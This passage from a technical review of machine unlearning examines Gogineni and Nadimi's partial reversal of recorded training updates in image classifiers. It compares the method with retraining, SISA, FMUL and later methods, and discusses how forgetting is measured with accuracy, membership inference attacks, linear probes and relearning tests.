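The experiments used four image datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and OrganAMNIST, a collection of greyscale CT images of 11 body organs. The ten architectures ranged from a network of two fully connected layers to ViT-Large, a 24-layer vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Gogineni and Nadimi trained three networks on each dataset for 8 epochs with batches of 128, then removed one class: the 3s from MNIST and SVHN, the cats from CIFAR-10 and one organ from OrganAMNIST.

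The experiments used random masks at the highest sparsity that kept target accuracy at zero. Each result therefore comes from the weakest removal that left the network unable to recognise any target images.

The accuracies appear to have been measured on held-out images. Gogineni and Nadimi label their graphs as validation accuracy, and their figures for single classes are multiples of 0.1%, which fits CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class. They do not separately report accuracy on the training images they removed.

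Gogineni and Nadimi compared partial reversal with retraining from scratch, SISA, full reversal and FMUL ("fast yet effective machine unlearning"), a method by Tarun and colleagues. In FMUL, the developer generates noise that maximises the loss on the target class, trains the network briefly on this noise and some retained data, and then repairs it with more retained data. Gogineni and Nadimi left out the repair step of both FMUL and full reversal.

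The table gives retained accuracy in percent. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the three retained classes reported individually for each network.

| Dataset | Network | Retrained | SISA | Full reversal | Partial reversal | Lowest class, partial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two-layer network | 97.85 | 96.27 | 59.58 | 95.39 | 90.75 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 97.80 | 92.21 | 65.89 | 97.11 | 95.81 |
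| MNIST | ResNet9 | 99.24 | 96.62 | 74.81 | 98.62 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 77.18 | 61.15 | 16.77 | 75.46 | 75.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 73.61 | 67.02 | 13.64 | 73.72 | 44.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple ViT | 65.77 | 57.78 | 21.66 | 63.27 | 43.50 |
| SVHN | VGG19 | 93.72 | 88.71 | 22.29 | 90.12 | 56.86 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 92.23 | 88.73 | 17.24 | 89.57 | 86.50 |
| SVHN | Simple ViT | 90.50 | 80.78 | 24.25 | 88.39 | 79.27 |
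| OrganAMNIST | AlexNet | 87.71 | 76.86 | 40.73 | 81.30 | 36.67 |
| OrganAMNIST | ResNet50 | 92.79 | 80.21 | 18.03 | 89.89 | 83.88 |
| OrganAMNIST | ViT-Large | 86.77 | 76.45 | 15.15 | 85.00 | 65.23 |

Partial reversal came closest to retraining with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the two were practically equal, and fell furthest behind, by 6.4 points, with AlexNet. It beat SISA in eleven of the twelve combinations and FMUL in nine. FMUL did better with LeNet and ResNet9 on MNIST, and with AlexNet, where it led by 5.2 points.

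Full reversal left ResNet18 with a retained accuracy of 13.6% on CIFAR-10. A network that put every image in the same retained class would score 11.1%, because there are nine retained classes of equal size. It would also have a target accuracy of zero, so a target accuracy of zero does not alone show that a method removed the target class selectively.

### Losses in individual classes

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, partial reversal matched the retrained model's average accuracy, but the network recognised only 44.7% of the birds. With AlexNet on OrganAMNIST, average retained accuracy was 81.3%, but accuracy on class 0 was 36.7%. Gogineni and Nadimi nevertheless describe the effect on retained classes as a "minimal negative influence". They report three randomly chosen classes for each dataset, so accuracy on other classes may have been even lower.

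The paper gives no class-by-class figures for the original or retrained networks, so the damage to a single class is hard to measure exactly. Its tests of relabelling and gradient ascent on the same architectures give some indication. After those methods, AlexNet still recognised 81% to 85% of class 0, so partial reversal probably lowered its accuracy on that class by more than 40 percentage points. ResNet18 still recognised 56% to 64% of birds, so it was probably weak on them to begin with, but partial reversal seems to have made it worse.

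Full reversal lowered accuracy much more on most classes. On MNIST, it reduced the two-layer network's accuracy on 7s to 0.4% but left its accuracy on 9s at 99.6%. With AlexNet, accuracy on the three reported classes ended at 1.3%, 99.9% and 1.3%. This pattern would fit a network that assigns most images to a few classes.

#### Heatmaps of what the network uses

Gogineni and Nadimi also made class activation maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that contribute most to a predicted class. Each map is a sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their importance for that class. The examples show LeNet on MNIST images of 7s and 8s. After partial reversal, the heatmaps highlight much the same regions as before, whereas after full reversal some important regions fade.

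They argue that these changes explain why full reversal performs poorly on retained classes, but their figures for 7s contradict this. LeNet recognised 96.0% of 7s after full reversal and 95.8% after partial reversal, so the altered heatmaps did not come with a loss of accuracy on that digit. They include no heatmaps for the target class, which could have shown whether the network still responded to features of a 3.

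### How much they had to subtract

Gogineni and Nadimi repeated the removal at several sparsity levels, starting from zero, which is full reversal. Retained accuracy was poor at zero sparsity and close to its original level at the highest workable sparsity. Some recovery was inevitable, because at 100% sparsity the developer subtracts nothing and the network does not change. Target accuracy reached zero while most of each update was still in place, which is a more informative finding than the recovery.

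The highest workable sparsity ranged from 62% to 96%, so the developer had to subtract between 4% and 38% of the entries. All three MNIST networks reached 75%. The three OrganAMNIST networks reached 62% to 72%, while at least one CIFAR-10 network reached 96%. The storage saving varies with sparsity, around the reported average of 75%. At 62% sparsity, the log still takes up 38% of the original space.

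A developer who chose 75% in advance because it worked on MNIST would have stored too little to remove the target class from any of the OrganAMNIST networks.

### Mask types and the number of affected batches

Another experiment compared full reversal with random, magnitude-based and global masks when 2% to 10% of batches were affected. Full reversal harmed retained accuracy more as the share of affected batches grew. Random masks preserved this accuracy better than magnitude-based and global masks on all four datasets, though those two also subtract more at the same sparsity.

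Gogineni and Nadimi do not say which data they targeted in this experiment. They can't have targeted a whole class throughout, because a class that makes up a tenth of the data must appear in at least a tenth of the batches. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the batches is about 39, and those could contain as few as 40 scattered target images or nearly all 5,000 images of a class.

The graphs also omit target accuracy for this experiment. A mask can preserve retained accuracy by removing very little, so the graphs cannot show which type of mask best balances forgetting and performance.

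### What the preprint shows about repeated runs

The March 2024 preprint describes a smaller study with two datasets (MNIST and OrganAMNIST), five architectures and no comparison with retraining, SISA or FMUL. Its main results agree with those of the larger study. For instance, Gogineni and Nadimi report that ResNet9 on OrganAMNIST had a retained accuracy of 15.6% after full reversal and 87.3% after partial reversal.

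Neither version reports the spread over repeated runs. Four combinations of network and dataset appear in both versions of Gogineni and Nadimi's paper, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the results vary:

| Retained accuracy (%) | Full reversal, preprint | Full reversal, journal | Partial reversal, preprint | Partial reversal, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 51.93 | 59.58 | 94.47 | 95.39 |
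| LeNet, MNIST | 65.90 | 65.89 | 96.86 | 97.11 |
| ResNet9, MNIST | 68.04 | 74.81 | 98.33 | 98.62 |
| AlexNet, OrganAMNIST | 9.90 | 40.73 | 80.44 | 81.30 |

The averages for partial reversal differ by less than one point between the preprint and the journal version. The results for full reversal vary much more. With AlexNet, retained accuracy after full reversal was 31 points higher in the journal version. With ResNet9, accuracy on 9s was 95.8% in the preprint and 0.1% in the journal version, so which classes the model still recognizes after full reversal may depend largely on chance or on details of the set-up.

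Accuracy on individual classes may also vary widely after partial reversal. AlexNet's accuracy on the first OrganAMNIST class was 62.0% in the preprint and 36.7% in the journal version. This comparison assumes that the preprint numbers the classes from 1, as its mention of a "class 11" suggests. The hardware changed between the versions and other settings may have too, so these differences are only a rough guide to random variation.

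### Masks for relabelling and gradient ascent

Gogineni and Nadimi applied the same idea to relabelling and to gradient ascent. At each step of the removal, the developer calculates a new gradient instead of using a stored update, multiplies it by a mask and applies only the entries that remain. The mask shifts by one position after each epoch, so different weights change in the next epoch.

Masking raised average retained accuracy in all twelve combinations for both methods, by about 3 points for relabelling and 4 for gradient ascent. Four examples show how much the gain varied:

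| Retained accuracy (%) | Relabelling | Masked relabelling | Gradient ascent | Masked gradient ascent | Partial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 87.66 | 90.62 | 94.33 | 94.72 | 97.11 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 57.07 | 66.31 | 65.62 | 72.70 | 75.46 |
| AlexNet, OrganAMNIST | 75.53 | 80.37 | 78.75 | 81.78 | 81.30 |
| ResNet50, OrganAMNIST | 91.85 | 94.15 | 60.93 | 71.71 | 89.89 |

Target accuracy was below 3% in every case but not always zero. Partial reversal had the highest retained accuracy of the three masked methods in eight of the twelve combinations. In the other four, masked relabelling or masked gradient ascent had the highest. Neither needs stored updates, but both require the developer to still have the target data.

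Masking did not help every class. With VGG19 on SVHN, masked relabelling raised accuracy on 5s from 29.0% to 71.1% but lowered it on 8s from 73.6% to 71.0%.

For relabelling, Gogineni and Nadimi tuned the unmasked version until its target accuracy was zero or close to that of the masked version, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between partial and full reversal. In the preprint, masked relabelling seemed to improve the two-layer network's retained accuracy on MNIST by 4.9 points, but the masked network still recognised 0.9% of the 3s while the unmasked one recognised none. In the journal version, both had a target accuracy of zero, and the gain was only 1.2 points. A small difference in how completely a method suppresses the target class may therefore account for much of an apparent advantage.

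Over several epochs, masking may act much like a smaller learning rate. Gogineni and Nadimi argue that the two differ because masking prevents most weights from changing, but this is true only within one epoch, since the mask changes between epochs. If a new random mask selects 25% of the weights each epoch, about 94% of all weights will have changed at least once after ten epochs.

#### Opposite layer schedules

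Gogineni and Nadimi make few changes in the early layers and more in the later ones when they use gradient ascent, and do the reverse when they use relabelling. The early layers contain general features that all classes share. They want to protect these features from gradient ascent, but argue that the features can withstand wrong labels.

The fact that classes share early features is thus a reason to protect the early layers in one method and to change them freely in the other. This could make sense if the two methods affected those layers very differently, but mathematically their average effects appear to be similar.

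A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, called cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the labelled class, and just the predicted probability for every other class. Suppose a network with ten classes gives a target image a probability of 0.91 for its true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the two methods push the scores as follows:

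| Method | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Relabelling, averaged over the nine wrong labels | −0.91 | +0.10 |

Both methods push the true class down nine times as hard as they push each of the other nine classes up. The gradients in all earlier layers follow from these values by the chain rule, so on average the two methods also push every layer in the same direction, though relabelling pushes about ten times harder at first. The directions match exactly only when the other nine classes have equal probabilities, and the methods diverge as training continues.

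A single wrong label pulls an image towards one particular class, which could justify caution in the later layers. But Gogineni and Nadimi's formula uses all the target images in each step, so for a class with thousands of images these pulls would largely cancel out. The pull also gives no reason to think early layers are safe to change.

Evidence from other methods mostly supports sparing the early layers. *Unmerge* (2026) introduces a removal method that adds and subtracts sets of parameter changes. It reports that leaving the first 35 of 40 convolutional layers in a ResNet-50 unchanged preserved the forgetting and raised accuracy on retained and test data by 2 to 5 points. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, likewise make small edits in early layers and larger ones in deep layers. Neither method subtracts recorded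 updates, so they support the schedule in partial reversal only indirectly.

There may be a better argument for the opposite schedule in relabelling. *Unlearning Comparator* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting altered networks, describes a case in which ordinary relabelling mainly changed the later layers, and the target images still formed a distinct cluster in the network's internal features. Restricting how much the later layers can change might force relabelling to alter those features instead of just the final decision. This would be a reason to expect deeper forgetting, whereas Gogineni and Nadimi had in mind the protection of retained classes.

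The researchers did not try the schedules the other way round. Masking improved average retained accuracy with both schedules, so the gain may come from changing fewer weights at a time, regardless of which layers they are in.

### Limits of the study's design

#### No repair after full reversal

Gogineni and Nadimi call the comparison without repair fair because partial reversal received no repair either. It is the relevant comparison for a developer who no longer has the retained data. But the 2020 method includes repair when many batches are affected, so the experiments do not show that partial reversal beats the complete method. A fuller test would compare the accuracy and total computation of partial reversal with those of full reversal followed by repair, for instance after one and five epochs. Gogineni and Nadimi report no running times.

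#### No plain scaling

Partial reversal subtracts less than full reversal, and it does so at randomly chosen positions. Gogineni and Nadimi did not run the control that would separate these two effects, which is to subtract the same fraction of every entry without a mask. At 75% sparsity in every layer, this would mean subtracting a quarter of each recorded update. With a layer schedule, each layer would need its own fraction. If the control reached zero target accuracy and kept retained accuracy as high as partial reversal does, the benefit would come from subtracting less, and the masks would only save storage.

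#### Unknown batches

Partial reversal removed the chosen class and preserved most of the others. It could not have done this with ordinary shuffled batches of 128, so Gogineni and Nadimi probably grouped the data somehow.

The meaning of the results depends on how Gogineni and Nadimi grouped the training images into batches. If the target class had batches to itself, the damage from full reversal must have come from overshoot, not from batches that mixed target and retained images, as they claim. But the target class was probably more spread out. In the comparison of mask types, the accuracy scale for ResNet50 on OrganAMNIST goes down only to about 80%, even though up to a tenth of the batches were affected. Removing a whole class by full reversal left the same architecture at 18% accuracy, so it probably affected a much larger share of the batches. Without a description of the batches,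 readers can't tell how well partial reversal would work after ordinary training.

#### Short training

After 8 epochs, many of the networks were far from fully trained. On CIFAR-10, the retrained ResNet18 reached 73.6% on the retained classes, compared with 86.0% for Hatami and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18 and about 95% for the retrained networks in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026). Training for 200 epochs would produce 25 times as many updates and a log 25 times as large. Later training would also have more time to correct the early updates, which could make the overshoot worse. A sparsity that works after 8 epochs might not work after 200.

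#### No attack

In the preprint, Gogineni and Nadimi call accuracy on target and retained data the "membership inference metric". The journal version's introduction also lists this metric as a key measure, but the experiments again report accuracy. Neither version includes a membership inference attack like the one Graves and colleagues ran. The results therefore provide no direct evidence that partial reversal protects the people whose data a developer removes, although privacy is the first reason Gogineni and Nadimi give for unlearning.

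They also do not report how the final layer's biases changed. Hatami and colleagues found that several other removal methods made the target class's bias strongly negative, so the network stopped predicting the class but kept much of what it had learned about it. Checking whether partial reversal does the same would require only the biases before and after removal.

### No independent test so far

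As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of partial reversal and no later paper that tests it, so all the direct evidence comes from the two researchers who proposed it. *PRUNE* (2025) compares its own removal method with retraining, SISA and a baseline named after the 2020 amnesiac paper, among others, but not with partial reversal. Hatami and colleagues include relabelling, gradient ascent and two methods that choose weights by their importance in their comparison, but no method that subtracts recorded updates.

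## How forgetting and kept performance are judged

Most papers on unlearning judge success by low target accuracy and high retained accuracy. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025), for instance, treats zero target accuracy as complete forgetting. Gogineni and Nadimi judged partial reversal by the same two numbers. Both are quick to measure, but a developer can score almost perfectly on them without removing anything.

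### Blocking one output

Suppose a developer adds a line of code that stops a classifier from ever answering "cat". Its accuracy on cats drops to zero. Its accuracy on the other classes stays the same or rises slightly, because dogs it used to mislabel as cats now get its second-choice label, which is sometimes correct. The parameters have not changed, and deleting the line restores the original accuracy on cats.

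Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, tried this on ResNet-18. They set the final layer's weights for one class to zero and its bias to −10,000, so that the model could never predict that class. This changes 513 of about 11.2 million parameters. For this edit and three removal methods, they measured the distance from a retrained model by adding the difference in retained accuracy to the difference in target accuracy. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over five removed classes. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes.

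| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93.73 | 89.50 | 81.39 |
| Blocked output | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SSD | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| LFSSD | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| UnAct | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.14 |

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the method of Foster and colleagues, shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the target data than for the training data as a whole. LFSSD is a version that needs no labels. UnAct weakens the late parts of the network that respond most strongly to the target images. Blocking the output came about as close to retraining as any of these methods. Muizz and colleagues conclude that a small distance on this measure means only that the network no longer predicts the class.

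By the same calculation, partial reversal differed from retraining by an average of 2.3 points across Gogineni and Nadimi's twelve combinations. The figures are not directly comparable because the networks differ, but accuracy results of this kind cannot show that partial reversal removes more than blocking an output does.

At least one published method trains the network to give the output that the original network would already give with the target class blocked. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) takes the original network's probabilities, sets the target class to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. If cat is the target class and the original network gives a picture 90% for cat, 6% for dog and 4% for deer, the network learns to answer 60% dog and 40% deer.

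Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, proved that a network can match a retrained model's outputs perfectly and still differ from it internally. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the final layer turns 512 internal features into ten scores, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any score. A network could shift the features of every target image along one of these directions. Its answers would still be identical to the retrained model's, but anyone who examined its features could pick out the target images.

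This matters for partial reversal because the method leaves about 90% of each recorded update in the early layers. A target accuracy of zero could come from changes to the last layers alone. Muizz and colleagues needed to edit only the last block of ResNet-18 and the classifier weights applied to its output.

However, updates left in the early layers are not necessarily a failure. Yong and colleagues compared networks stage by stage using CKA, a similarity score on which 1 means that two networks respond almost identically to the same images. In the first three of four stages, the original network, before any unlearning, scored about 0.9 against a retrained one, so its early layers were much the same with or without the target class. The networks differed in the last stage, where the original scored 0.58 on target images, while a retrained network scored 0.80 against other retrained networks.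 For class removal, it therefore matters more how much partial reversal leaves in the later layers, where it subtracts only about half of each update.

### The right accuracy for scattered examples

Accuracy on the removed images should fall to zero when a whole class is removed, but should stay much higher when the images are scattered across classes. Fang and colleagues tested both cases on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by retraining a network without the removed images. When they removed four classes, the retrained network recognised none of the removed images. When they removed 1,000 images chosen at random from the whole training set, the retrained network still classified 76.0% of them correctly, close to its 75.0% on new images. The original network had scored 99.8% on the same 1,000 images, so correct removal should lower accuracy on them by about 24 points.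 Relabelling without access to the retained data lowered it only to 95.0%, 19 points too high.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue that after forgetting, a network should treat the target examples like unseen ones rather than do badly on them. For each batch of target images, their method picks held-out images from the same classes in the same proportions and averages the network's predictions on them. It then trains the network to give the target images that average prediction. This suggests that a developer who has no retrained model can do a quick check by testing whether accuracy on the removed examples is about the same as on new examples from the same classes. This check works for ordinary examples, but unusual ones may be harder to classify than the new examples.

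### The average gap to a retrained model

Many recent papers combine several measures into one number. They measure how far the altered network is from a retrained model on each, ignore the sign, and take the average. Fang and colleagues did this for LOFT, their projection method, after removing the four Tiny-ImageNet classes:

| Measure (%) | Retrained | LOFT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, retained training images | 99.67 | 98.59 | 1.08 |
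| Accuracy, target training images | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Accuracy, test images of retained classes | 75.44 | 74.27 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy, test images of target classes | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Success of a membership inference attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average gap is (1.08 + 1.48 + 1.17 + 0.50 + 0.00) / 5 = 0.85 points.

The average gap grows when a method forgets too much as well as when it forgets too little, a distinction that target accuracy alone does not capture. Computing it requires a full retraining, which took 858 seconds here, while LOFT's own optimisation took 0.24 seconds. The average gap is therefore useful mainly to researchers who compare methods on benchmarks.

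One measure can dominate an average of several. Muizz and colleagues also averaged the gaps from retraining in target accuracy, retained accuracy and attack success. On CIFAR-10, the attack flagged 30.4% of the target images as training data in the retrained networks and none after UnAct. That difference alone contributes 30.4 / 3 = 10.1 points to UnAct's average gap of 10.17. SSD was further from retraining in accuracy, but its average gap was slightly smaller, at 9.94, because the attack still flagged 0.9% of its target images.

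Becker and Liebig give another reason to report the parts separately. A method can improve a combined score by raising retained accuracy without removing any more information about the target data.

### Membership attacks tuned to single examples

That test used a simple attack. Muizz and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell retained training images from test images by how spread out the network's predicted probabilities were, then counted how many target images it classified as training data. For retrained networks, the figures were 30.4% on CIFAR-10, 17.1% on CIFAR-20 and 7.2% on CIFAR-100. After each of the three removal methods on ResNet-18, they were 0.9% or less. The retrained networks never trained on the target images, so figures this far below theirs are a sign of overshoot rather than more thorough forgetting.

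A damaged network can also produce a low attack score. These attacks rely on a network being more confident about images it trained on, and a badly damaged network may not be confident about any of them. Yong and colleagues found an attack score of 20.1 after UNSIR, the noise-based method that Gogineni and Nadimi tested as FMUL, which is slightly better than the 26.3 they found for a retrained network. But the UNSIR network classified only 27.6% of the retained images correctly, against 98.7% for the retrained one.

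An attack recall of zero, which Graves and colleagues found after full reversal, needs two controls. The same attack should be run on a retrained model and on retained training images, which it should still recognise. If it misses those images too, the network or the attack is at fault, and the zero is little evidence of removal. Becker and Liebig point out that an attack can also fail because the attacker chose poor settings or the wrong kind of attack model, and someone may invent a better attack later.

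A single confidence threshold for all images works badly because a network is confident about an easy picture whether or not it trained on it. Stronger attacks therefore judge each example separately. In an attack called U-LiRA, the attacker trains many networks with a particular example and then removes it from them, and trains many others without it. This gives two ranges of confidence for that example. Suppose both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the averages are 0.70 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. If the network under test has a confidence of 0.69, it is about five times as likely to belong to the first group, so the attacker concludes that the network trained on the example.

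The drawback of this method is the large number of networks it needs. To test partial reversal this way, the attacker would also need a log of updates for every network in the first group.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's unlearning method, AMUN, trains the network further on slightly altered copies of the images to be forgotten that it misclassifies. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that after AMUN removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, even strong attacks did no better than guessing.

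### Traces left by the removal

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny also found that the existing class-removal methods he tested were vulnerable to his attack, MIA-NN, which they were not designed to resist. Those methods mainly adjust the probability of the removed class. A network retrained without cats will probably classify most cats as dogs, because dogs are the most similar class left, but a network that only learned to avoid "cat" may spread its answers differently. MIA-NN detects this difference from the probabilities of the classes nearest the removed one.

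His remedy divides the removed class's probability among the other classes, then adjusts each share by how similar that class is to the removed one. Compared with the best earlier method, this cut the gap to retrained models on CIFAR-10 by 46% under MIA-NN and 19% under U-LiRA.

A simpler test compares the classes that the altered and retrained networks assign to the forgotten images. Muizz and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the two networks agreed on 65.5% of these images after SSD and 62.4% with the blocked output, but on only 31.4% after UnAct, even though UnAct had come closest to retraining in accuracy. The test takes a few seconds once a retrained model exists.

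Partial reversal could do well here, since it never trains the network to give wrong answers. But its masks are chosen at random, regardless of which classes resemble one another, and nobody has published which classes the network assigns to the forgotten images.

### How fast the network relearns

If a network has lost a class, it should need about as much training to relearn it as a network that never learned it. A relearning test trains both networks on a few examples of the class and compares how long they take to learn it. The test can reveal knowledge that removal has suppressed but not erased, and it simulates an attack by someone who has the parameters and a few of the removed images.

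Yong and colleagues used five target images from CIFAR-10 and counted the epochs until accuracy on new images of the class reached 90%:

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retained accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| "Amnesiac" | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

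SCRUB trains the network to imitate the original on retained data and to differ from it on target data. POUR-D also tries to change the internal features. The "Amnesiac" baseline's settings include a learning rate and a number of epochs, so it is almost certainly relabelling rather than full reversal.

After SSD and POUR-D, the networks relearned the class much sooner than the retrained networks did and kept more of their other abilities, so some of their knowledge of the class had probably survived. SCRUB's result is harder to interpret because its retained accuracy was zero. The network may simply have learned to give every image the same label, which requires no knowledge of the class. Relearning speed therefore means little unless retained accuracy is reported with it.

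Relearning one part of the removed data can also restore performance on another part. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) removed two groups of points, A and B, from a small two-dimensional classifier. Accuracy on A fell from 100% to 2%, then rose to 93% when they retrained the classifier on B alone. When they instead removed A first and then both groups together, the same retraining raised accuracy on A only to 30%. Their explanation is that ordinary removal suppresses all the data through one shared mechanism, so undoing the suppression for one part undoes it for the rest.

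Partial reversal might behave differently, since it subtracts old changes instead of training in new ones. But it leaves most of the recorded changes in place, which could speed up relearning.

### Probes of internal layers

A linear probe tests whether the network's internal features still separate the target class from the others. The tester freezes the earlier layers and replaces the final layer with a new one trained on the true labels. If the new layer recognises the target class, the earlier layers still carry the information needed to identify it. Blocking the output for the target class fails this test because it leaves the network's features unchanged.

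Yong and colleagues trained probes for ten epochs on networks from which they had removed one CIFAR-10 class:

| Network | Target accuracy, outputs | Target accuracy, probe | Retained accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| "Amnesiac" | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |

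Different tests give different results for the same networks. The "Amnesiac" network did not relearn the class in any run, but the probe detected far more information about the class in it than in a retrained network. SCRUB matched retraining under the probe but differed clearly from it on other measures of the features. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) likewise found that methods rank differently when they are tested on internal features instead of outputs.

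Even the retrained network scored 45.1%, because features it learned from trucks and birds also help identify aeroplanes. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore argues that a probe's accuracy means little on its own, and subtracts the accuracy of the same probe on a retrained model. For the "Amnesiac" network, this leaves 74.7 − 45.1 = 29.6 points.

The retrained figure also varies widely between studies. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, probes recognised 77.4% of a removed CIFAR-10 class in retrained networks and 92.5% after relabelling. For a single CIFAR-100 class, the probes did better on retrained networks (85.2%) than on the originals (75.0%). Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and one class is not enough to rank methods.

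Muizz and colleagues used a different score, the chance that the probe ranks a random target image above a random image from another class. This score was at least 0.98 after every method and about 0.96 to 0.98 for retrained networks. Because the scores were so close, the probe could not separate good methods from bad ones.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds an untrained network with random parameters as a second reference to show how much of a probe's success comes from the images themselves. This reference would be particularly useful for full and partial reversal, which can move a network back towards its random starting point.

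Probes take little compute to train, but they require labelled images of the target class and access to the network's internals. *DECAF* (2026) avoids the extra training by checking whether the features of target images still form a tight cluster far from the other classes.

Retrained networks also differ from one another. Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks to find the normal range on six measures of the internal features. An eleventh retrained network stayed within the range on five measures and was borderline on one. Every removal method fell clearly outside the range on all six, except one method that was borderline on two. This is good evidence that the methods differ from retraining, but the test required eleven retrainings, and a network inside the range could still hold traces that the six measures miss.

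Researchers also disagree about whether retraining is the right standard. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) uses new probes to recover removed classes from retrained networks too, and proposes a method, ERASE, that keeps such recovery near zero. This stricter standard suits a company that releases a network's features and wants nobody to use them to recognise a certain class. Erasing a person's data doesn't require it, because a retrained model learned whatever it can do with that person's photograph from other people's photographs.

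### Comparing methods fairly

Every method has a setting that trades forgetting against performance, and a comparison at one setting can mislead badly. SSD changes a parameter only if it is at least α times as important for the target data as for the training data as a whole. Muizz and colleagues varied α on CIFAR-10 and measured the same distance from retraining as before:

| α | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
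|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (points) | 60.06 | 20.66 | 8.53 | 0.29 | 93.49 |

With α set to 8, SSD is almost indistinguishable from retraining in accuracy. At 10, it changes too little to remove the class, so its accuracy is about as far from retraining as the untouched network's. The choice of α could therefore make SSD look excellent or useless in a paper proposing a rival method.

Sparsity plays the same role in partial reversal. A fair comparison would test each type of mask, and plain scaling without a mask, across the whole range from 0% to 100%, and plot retained accuracy against forgetting. A method whose curve is higher everywhere is better, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much forgetting the developer needs. Target accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting for this plot because once it reaches zero, it stays there however much more the developer subtracts.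 The gap to a retrained model under a probe or an attack would be more informative.

When a full curve takes too much compute, researchers can hold one aim fixed and compare results on the other. Qian and colleagues compared how well language models resisted relearning, including only those that had lost at most 10% of their accuracy on retained material. Muizz and colleagues did the reverse, requiring a target accuracy of zero and choosing the setting with the highest retained accuracy. This rule picked the same setting as a comparison with retrained models in eight of nine cases, so a developer can tune for accuracy without retraining. The tuning should use different images from the final test, but Muizz and colleagues used the same images for both.

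All methods also need the same access to retained data and the same amount of repair. In Fang and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet test, this mattered more than the choice of method:

| Method | Average gap without retained data | Average gap with retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.67 | 0.21 |
| Relabelling | 6.85 | 0.62 |

Relabelling does better in the first comparison and gradient ascent in the second. But the retained data slowed both methods, gradient ascent from 13 to 218 seconds and relabelling from 13 to 438. A fair test of partial against full reversal would likewise give both the same amount of repair fine-tuning and measure forgetting again afterwards.

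Averages hide cases where one retained class loses far more accuracy than the rest, as birds did in Gogineni and Nadimi's ResNet18, and cases where one removal request fails while most succeed. With SSD on a vision transformer, Muizz and colleagues found an average retained accuracy of 78.9% over five requests, but only 9.6% in one of them. UnAct's lowest retained accuracy was 85.3%. Gogineni and Nadimi removed only one class from each dataset, so their results don't show how partial reversal varies from request to request. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) follows a better practice by reporting relearning and probe results for each removed class, as well as the average and the worst case.

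The choice of class matters too. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* criticises removing a random class, and instead removes classes similar to those in the network's next tasks, where any surviving knowledge of the removed classes is most likely to help.

### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy tests are fast and need only the network's answers. They are enough when the developer only wants to change the network's behaviour. If a shop stops selling a product and no longer wants its image search to suggest it, customers see only the suggestions, so what the internal layers can still recognise doesn't matter to them. Requiring a probe to fail would be odd in that case, since retrained networks often don't meet that standard either. But the shop could get the same result by blocking the output, which takes one line of code and no log of updates. Partial reversal is therefore usually unnecessary when accuracy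 is a sufficient test.

For privacy and legal erasure, the concern is instead what someone could extract from the parameters. Anyone with a copy of the network can train a new final layer or fine-tune it on a few images, and neither retained nor target accuracy shows what they could recover. Accuracy is even less useful for a single record, because the network classifies that example either correctly or incorrectly, and a model retrained without it could do either.

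Laguna and colleagues, who focus on removing single examples for privacy, measure forgetting with membership inference attacks, but treat these as a proxy for any remaining signal, not as a guarantee. The most relevant test of partial reversal's value for privacy would be an attack tuned to single examples, run after ordinary shuffled training, with the results compared to those from retrained models.

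## Later methods: masks chosen from gradients and reversal from checkpoints

Partial reversal picks entries at random and needs a log of every update. Later methods avoid both. Some use gradients to decide which parameters of the trained network may change. Others, aimed at large language models, estimate the target data's effect by returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved during training.

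### Choosing parameters by their gradients

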